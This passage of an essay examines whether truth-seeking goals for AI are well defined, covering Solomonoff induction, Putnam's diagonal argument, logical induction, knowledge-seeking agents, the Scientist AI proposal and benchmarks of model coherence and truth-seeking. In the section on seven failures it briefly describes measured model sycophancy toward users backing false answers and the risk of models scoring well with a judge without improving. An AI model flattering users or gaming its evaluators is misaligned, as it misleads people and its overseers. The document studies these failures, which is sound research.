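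This reply relies on treating the prior as a weighted average of a pool of predictors that includes every computable one. Suppose a predictor with a weight of 1/8 gave the observed sequence a probability of 0.4. The average must then have given it at least 0.4/8 = 0.05. A predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so the predictor's loss is 1.32 bits and the average's is at most 4.32. The average's loss can exceed the predictor's by at most 3 bits, because 8 = 2³, however long the sequence gets and whatever produces it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves that, in general, the average's loss exceeds that of a predictor of weight *w* by at most −log *w*.

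Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat Solomonoff's prior in this kind of contest, but added that people might one day use uncomputable physics to help them think. Demski observed that some other uncomputable priors dominate Solomonoff's, so the aim of matching every computable predictor doesn't single out Solomonoff's prior.

Dai then changed the contest from assigning probabilities to guessing bits. Suppose an uncomputable process always makes the next bit the opposite of what a learner with Solomonoff's prior would guess. The learner is always wrong, and someone who says "0" every time does infinitely better. Yudkowsky granted that such an environment can defeat a decision method. But he expected the learner's probabilities to approach one half, so its loss in bits would still exceed any computable predictor's by only a finite amount. He asked for an example without an adversary.

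Dai's answer used a sequence of longer and longer blocks of 1s, with a 0 after each block. The block lengths are busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. A bet on 0 pays 1 if a 0 comes up, and a bet on 1 always pays 1/2¹⁰⁰. A person can prove that the blocks soon become so long that it is best to bet on 1 every time. Dai reckoned that a learner with Solomonoff's prior keeps betting on 0 at places that are easy to describe, such as when a block reaches twice the length of the previous one, and forgoes the small payment each time. If he is right, matching every computable predictor in bits doesn't guarantee matching every computable betting strategy.

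Other commenters argued that because every prior based on descriptions leaves something out, the gap can't help us choose between priors. We have to stop somewhere, they said, and computability may be as good a place as any. They thereby conceded Dai's broader claim that every formal prior of this kind has the same problem. They also overlooked that priors differ in how much they omit, since the one based on set theory gives some probability to a box that solves the ordinary halting problem. A third suggestion, in the comments on Dai's later post, was to let the agent believe in a device that is right relative to some chosen universe of sets. The commenter granted that indefinite extensibility then "gets packed into the choice of set theory".

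### Putnam's construction

Yudkowsky's defence relies on a learner that nobody could run, because Solomonoff's prior isn't computable. In 1963 Putnam showed that no computable learner can detect every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Researchers still study the limits of computable inductive logics, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026).

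In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and write down the less likely bit, or 1 if the two are equally likely. Anyone who has the predictor's program can calculate this sequence, so it is computable. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

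Suppose a program predicts whether each day will be wet (1) or dry (0). Its probability of a wet day is the number of wet days so far plus one, divided by the number of days so far plus two. The first four steps are:

| Day | Probability of wet | Probability of dry | Bit we write | Sequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 101 |
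| 4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 1010 |

The sequence alternates forever. A child would soon spot the pattern, but this program loses at least one bit every day. We could have it check for alternation, but there would then be a different sequence it could never learn. Every computable predictor has such a sequence, though this doesn't mean the weather will follow it.

The average of all computable predictors learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, requires only that a program can approximate the prior from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value and never overshoot it. Solomonoff's own prior meets this weaker requirement, so it belongs to the class of priors it is meant to match.

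Sterkenburg shows that this success doesn't carry over to predictions. A prediction is one prior divided by another, and when the estimates of both are still rising, their ratio can go up or down. He proves by another diagonal argument that no program can approximate the predictions from below. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but we can never tell how close they are. If we relax the requirement again to allow all predictors of this sort, Putnam's original argument applies to the wider class.

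Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also doubts that Solomonoff's prior is a useful ideal to approximate, because every computable approximation loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, and any computable method counts as an approximation if we pick a suitable universal computer. Neth adds that different computable approximations don't always come to agree, so for any method we could run, we can't use the usual defence that the choice of computer stops mattering in the long run. Sterkenburg advises asking what assumptions a learning method makes and what kinds of data they suit. That seems right, and it means we have to choose which patterns a method should be able to learn.

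### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable learner with a more modest guarantee. It assigns probabilities to the sentences of one fixed formal language, such as that of arithmetic. Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, so it doesn't allow uncertainty about what follows from what one knows. But a real reasoner may know all the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether a distant digit of π is a 7.

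The learner publishes its probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 0.75. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Suppose the learner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the process proves the sentence, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, although the trader only ever risked a fixed amount.

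Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader "exploits" the prices if the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper one. They calculate this value under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems proved so far don't exclude. The learner meets their criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. They prove that for any process of producing theorems, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. Their method combines traders into a single one, adding more as the days pass, and finds prices at which the combined trader would choose not to trade.

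The language can include sentences about the prices themselves, such as one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders profit by buying this sentence below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or above. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the learner with no stable price. The criterion therefore considers only traders whose orders change continuously with the price, so there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell. Such sentences don't conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the learner can calculate its prices and the language can define them without defining truth.

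Garrabrant and colleagues compare the learner to someone filling in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On any day only finitely many sentences have a price above zero. The learner takes more sentences into account over time, but its language stays the same. The weather observer's spreadsheet has rows about air pressure from the start if her language has a word for it, and otherwise it never will. She can add new axioms in the old vocabulary and the guarantee still holds, but a new word would require a new spreadsheet and some way of translating the old one.

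Even with unlimited time, the learner comes to believe only the truths in its language that its axioms prove. The probabilities it assigns approach 1 for sentences the axioms prove and 0 for those they refute, but stay away from both for sentences they leave open. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic always has such open sentences, and in the standard view each is either true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that their algorithm is impractical, since it uses resources inefficiently and may take a very long time to reach good probabilities.

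The guarantee against exploitation has a clear meaning because the traders, the prices and the test for exploitation are all fixed in advance. Failure would mean that a trader's profits grow without limit while its risk stays bounded. The guarantee for averages of predictors is clear for the same reason. Neither guarantee requires a list of all truths or a weight for each one.

However, such a standard doesn't pick out a best learner. Raising a predictor's weight from 1/8 to 1/4 reduces its greatest possible lead over the average from three bits to two, but the extra weight comes from other predictors, whose greatest possible leads then increase. The choice of class also needs its own justification. Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on the traders would give a faster but less capable learner.

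### Definability, computability and size

Tarski, Putnam and Grim all use diagonal arguments, as Cantor did, but they reach different conclusions:

| Argument | What it is about | What it rules out | Do these things form a set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski | The true sentences of one rich language | A formula of that language that applies to exactly those sentences | Yes |
| Putnam | The computable sequences | A computable predictor that learns all of them | Yes |
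| Grim | All truths | A set that contains them all | No, if he is right |

The agent can't use its own language to define the set in the first row, and no computable agent can learn every sequence in the second. Both sets are countable, so their size isn't the obstacle. Dai's arguments belong with these two, since each shows that a particular prior leaves out something that a richer language can describe. They resemble Grim's only in that we can repeat them for every richer language.

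A reply to one of these arguments therefore may not work against another. Beall's coarse-grained reply to Grim doesn't affect Tarski's theorem, because the theorem is about sentences, and "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are different sentences even if they express the same proposition. The observer with only three questions about the weather avoids all three results, because a table with 256 entries can record the truth value of every proposition she can represent. A halting box would let a learner exceed Putnam's limit for ordinary computable sequences, and a stronger language would let it define truth for its old language, but neither would give it a set of all truths.

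## Which truths the truth-seeking goals proposed for AI range over

The observer with three questions avoids Tarski's, Putnam's and Grim's results because someone has fixed what she can be right or wrong about. Researchers who propose that an AI should seek knowledge or truth usually do the same by choosing a class of possible environments, a language or a list of test questions. Nobody seems to have applied Grim's argument to these goals, so everything below about how it applies to them is an inference, as are the remarks about new concepts that aren't attributed to a named author.

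### Knowledge-seeking agents

Most agents in reinforcement learning maximise a reward that somebody else defines. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), proposed one that needs no teacher because its goal is to explore its world completely. Two years later Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to worlds that involve chance. Their agent starts with a countable class of hypotheses about its environment. It gives each hypothesis *ν* a weight *w*(*ν*) and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its reward is information gain, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the difference in entropy between the prior and the posterior:

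information gain = H(*w*) − H(*w*′), where H(*w*) = −Σ *w*(*ν*) log₂ *w*(*ν*)

Here *w* holds the weights before an observation and *w*′ the weights after it. Entropy is high when the weight is spread over many hypotheses and zero when one hypothesis has all of it. If the weather observer has four equally probable hypotheses about what a storm does to air pressure, her entropy is 2 bits. A reading that rules out two of them lowers it to 1 bit, so she gains 1 bit of information.

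A surprising observation can make the gain negative. If her weights go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, her entropy rises from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit. But a Bayesian agent never expects a negative gain, and it chooses its actions by the gain it expects.

Orseau's first agent sought observations that were hard to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts such an agent, which would toss a fair coin forever because every toss is unpredictable. The 2013 agent gains nothing from tossing a coin it knows to be fair, because the tosses don't help it decide between hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues also show that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

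This goal covers one large question, which environment in the class is the actual one, along with whatever follows from the answer. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". The designer makes that choice, and it can greatly change the quantity. If a colleague considers the same four hypotheses but assigns a prior probability of 0.97 to one that survives the reading and 0.01 to each of the others, the reading that gave the observer 1 bit gives the colleague about 0.16 bits.

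Grim's argument doesn't affect the goal, because a countable class of environments is a set, and so is the collection of all its subsets, which are the propositions in this model. The reward also avoids the problem with counting truths. If the designer lists one environment twice under different names, the expected gain stays the same, because no observation could distinguish the two copies. An agent would also get no reward for coining "1 = 1" and "2 = 2".

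Whether there is a best outcome depends on the class of hypotheses. With four equally probable hypotheses, the agent can expect to gain at most 2 bits in total, but an infinite class can have infinite entropy, and then there is no such limit. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* restores a limit by giving the agent a finite lifetime. An agent that makes 100 yes-or-no observations can expect to gain at most 100 bits, and if it has finitely many actions to choose from, at least one of its plans is the best.

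The agent can't add hypotheses. If it is certain of one of its four hypotheses and the designer then adds a fifth with a weight of one half, its entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, although it hasn't observed or forgotten anything. It also wouldn't look for a fifth by itself, because a hypothesis with no weight adds nothing to the information gain it expects. The universal version of the agent uses Solomonoff's prior, which gives no weight to the hypothesis that Dai's black box really solves the halting problem, so it would expect to learn nothing from investigating whether the box does.

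Newer work applies the same reward to a smaller domain. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) trains language models that look up documents, and bases the reward on how much each document reduces uncertainty about the answer to a given question. The goal covers one question at a time, so whoever asks the question determines which truths it ranges over.

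### Scientist AI

The research organisation LawZero is working on a system that would estimate probabilities without having any goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns the probability of *y* given *x*. Statements must be true or false, so "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualify, but "Hello!" alone doesn't.

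Bengio and colleagues build their collection of statements in levels. The first level is a countable set of valid statements, and each later level adds statements about the probabilities that the system releases in answer to questions from earlier levels. Yu's hierarchy of propositions is similar, but it can always continue. Bengio and colleagues have one level for each whole number and then combine all the levels into one set, which they note is still countable. Grim's argument therefore doesn't rule out a set of all the true statements in it, just as it didn't rule out a set of all the truths that one agent will ever express.

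The levels also prevent a statement from being about the probability that the system releases for it. Bengio and colleagues want to include statements about the posterior too, such as that the posterior probability of rain is below 0.7, and they argue that the data and Bayes' rule settle whether these are true. These statements seem to need a similar restriction. Suppose a statement *s* says that the posterior probability of *s* is below one half, and that the posterior is certain and correct about every statement of this kind. If the posterior gives *s* a probability of 1, *s* is false, and if it gives *s* a probability of 0, *s* is true. So either *s* isn't a valid statement, even though it looks grammatical, or the posterior can't be certain and correct about every such statement.

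The Predictor answers only a fixed family of queries of limited length. If its vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) is finite, so is the number of possible queries. That number is still enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion three-token strings.

Let *P*ₙ be the posterior, the probabilities that follow from a chosen prior and a dataset of *n* observations. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective *J* such that

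*J*(*P*ₙ) = 0, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every other Predictor *Q*

The Predictor's goal is therefore to give the probability that the data support, not to believe truths. If the data support rain to degree 0.7, a perfect Predictor outputs 0.7 whether or not it rains. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The system would average over both and wouldn't seek an experiment to decide between them, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent would value that experiment.

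For a given prior, dataset and set of queries, this objective has a clear meaning and a single best outcome. But two versions of *J* can both meet the requirement and still rank the Predictors that fall short differently. Suppose the posterior is 0.5 on each of two queries. One Predictor is off by 0.2 on the first and exact on the second, while another is off by 0.1 on the first and 0.15 on the second. If *J* adds up squared errors, the totals are 0.04 and 0.0325, so the second Predictor is better. If *J* gives the second query triple weight, the second Predictor's total rises to 0.0775 while the first's stays at 0.04, so the first is better.

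Users pose the queries, and a separate component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that might help answer them. When a source claims something, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true, so that the system estimates whether it is true and not only what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues allow new observations only into a larger dataset for a later training run, even when the observations concern the effects of the system's own predictions. That run then aims at a different posterior. Two Predictors trained on different data could therefore each reach a *J* of zero and still disagree about the rain.

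New concepts may need special treatment, though new questions in familiar terms do not. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, training gives the Predictor an adequate grasp of the statements that matter, and they say developers should test this. When the data only weakly determine what a statement means, they recommend that the Predictor express uncertainty or not answer. That advice presumably covers words coined after training. It is sensible, but it means the objective gives the Predictor no incentive to learn the concepts behind those words.

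A Predictor that matches the posterior must also be coherent, and researchers can test coherence without knowing the correct answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested it in seven current language models, none of which had Scientist AI training. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a source being careful, and gives a claim probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. It should then give the claim 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it gives 0.8 when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent.

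The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. In every model, larger gaps between the two tended to go with larger errors. But coherent answers can still be inaccurate. In log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08, while its average distance from the true probability was 0.34. Potash could measure that distance only because he built each item to have a known answer.

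### Seven ways of not seeking truth

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a January 2026 study from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, takes truth-seeking to be a language model's ability to challenge its own trained-in beliefs by reasoning. It doesn't try to define success by reference to truth, because such definitions are hard to apply outside fields like mathematics. Instead it lists seven failures and looks for a measure of each:

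| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | A language model judges the answers |
| Caring too much about acceptability | A language model judges the answers |
| Parroting common wisdom | A language model judges the answers |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's first opinion predicts how its opinion changes |
| Latent sycophancy | Whether reasoning gets worse when a user backs a false answer |
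| Inconsistent beliefs | Whether a second model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps a second model predict outside information, such as search results |

The last measure didn't work. Different predictor models gave results that agreed poorly with each other, and the scores didn't correlate with LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. The other six looked promising. For example, the best judge's scores on difficult conceptual questions correlated with human ratings at 0.595, although it is unclear whether that correlation would hold if developers trained models to score well with the judge. The study presents its results as groundwork, not as conclusive evidence.

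Improvement on one measure rarely carried over to another. Training was useless or harmful about half the time outside the setting in which a model had trained. Only two combinations transferred significantly. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion about them, and training for accuracy on forecasts made forecasts more consistent. The study concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of loosely related abilities and recommends using several measures together.

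It also compared accuracy in two domains, forecasting events and predicting which academic papers a conference would accept. Accuracy in one was uncorrelated with accuracy in the other across different system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). This is a reason to doubt that a model's score on one list of questions shows how well it would do on truths in general, which is what an objective over all truths covers.

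*Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces the accompanying software, TruthSeekingGym, which researchers can use to test and train models. Its set of six metrics differs from the study's six promising measures. It includes ground-truth accuracy and a measure of whether a model's claims help to predict the world, which is close to the measure that failed.

Testing ground-truth accuracy requires questions with known answers. For forecasts, the study scores a model's probabilities with the quadratic penalty and can use the same score as a training reward, which improved forecasting considerably. The martingale test needs no answers. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian's changes of mind are unpredictable from the Bayesian's own starting point. If the observer could tell that tomorrow's evidence would probably make her more confident of rain, she should be more confident already.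 He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write this as

E[Δ*b* | *b*₀ = *p*] = 0 for every *p*

where *b*₀ is the belief at the start of the model's reasoning and Δ*b* is the change by the end. Their score is the slope of the line that best predicts Δ*b* from *b*₀. If a model starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, the changes are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the slope is about 0.17. The model has moved further in the direction it already leaned.

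He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, paper reviews and disputes from a Reddit forum. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. On forecasts, slopes further from zero were associated with less accurate probabilities. The Fellows study reports the same association for paper reviews, but He et al. say they did not demonstrate it.

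The test can mislead in both directions. A model that never changes its probabilities gets a perfect slope of zero, even if everything it believes is false. Suppose instead that a cautious model starts at 0.6 on ten claims, nine of them true, and at 0.4 on ten others, one of them true. It then reasons until it is certain of the right answer on all twenty. Its average change is +0.3 in the first group and −0.3 in the second, so the slope is 3. That is a large violation, even though the model's only fault was that its initial probabilities were too close to 0.5.

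In all of these proposals, researchers supply the propositions and can extend the list by adding a domain. Every list is finite, so Grim's argument doesn't apply. The martingale test doesn't need truth values, so it can cover disputes that have no answer key. But it does need an initial opinion from the model, so it can't be applied to a question the model was unable to frame.

### "Maximum truth-seeking"

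In April 2023 Elon Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tries to understand the nature of the universe. He launched the company xAI that July, and the goal stated on its website was to understand the true nature of the universe. Neither statement specifies which questions to answer, how to choose them or how to measure success.

"The universe" hardly narrows the domain, though "understand" may favour physics over trivial facts such as the number of dust motes on a desk. "Maximum" is harder to interpret. If it means believing as many truths as possible, and propositions are fine-grained, there may be no maximum to reach, and Grim's argument does bear on a goal for AI. A more charitable reading is that the system should be as willing as possible to follow the evidence. That aim concerns how the system reasons, so it doesn't need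 a totality of truths. It works as a rule for whatever comes up, but someone still has to say how to tell whether a system follows it.

Tests by others can supply a measure, though xAI's slogan doesn't specify that measure. Potash included xAI's Grok 4.7, which was significantly less coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol and more coherent than Claude Haiku 5.5. Coherence here means that a model's probabilities agree with each other. The result comes from fewer than a hundred items, with Grok on its low reasoning setting.

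### From 1,000 questions to 1,500

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its average quadratic penalty is 0.12. Later they add 500 questions about concepts that this version had no words for. They test an updated version on all 1,500, together with a rival:

| | Old 1,000 questions | New 500 questions | All 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.12 | – | – |
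| Updated version | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.147 |
| Rival | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.140 |

The updated version did better than the original on the old questions, and the rival did better than the updated version on the new ones. Both comparisons are sound, because each uses a single list of questions. Comparing the original's 0.12 with the updated version's 0.147 would be a mistake, since the average got worse only because the list now includes harder questions.

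We could give the original version a credence of 0.5 on every question it couldn't frame, much as Carr suggests for missing opinions. Its average over all 1,500 questions would then be 0.163, and the update would count as an improvement. That seems fair for yes-or-no questions, but the score for ignorance would be set by convention rather than measured.

The rival's lead over the full list also depends on how many questions the researchers chose to write about each concept. If they had written only 100 about the new concepts, with the same average penalties on them, the updated version would have led with an overall penalty of 0.113 to the rival's 0.118. Nothing about truth determines how many questions each concept should get, so none of these figures estimates the share of all truths that a model gets right.

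The other proposals have the same difficulty. A Scientist AI Predictor that matched its posterior perfectly on both occasions could still get a worse average penalty the second time. If its data contained no information about the 500 new questions, it would answer 0.5 to each and receive a penalty of 0.25 on each. A martingale score would probably change too if the new questions came from a different domain. He and colleagues, for example, found that with step-by-step reasoning the average slope was 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on the Reddit disputes.

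Even the comparison on the old 1,000 questions soon becomes less reliable. He and colleagues chose questions whose answers came out after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised them. An updated version's newer training data may include those answers, so its 0.10 could partly reflect memorisation. To check, the researchers would have to write new questions about the old concepts and assume that these were as hard as the originals.
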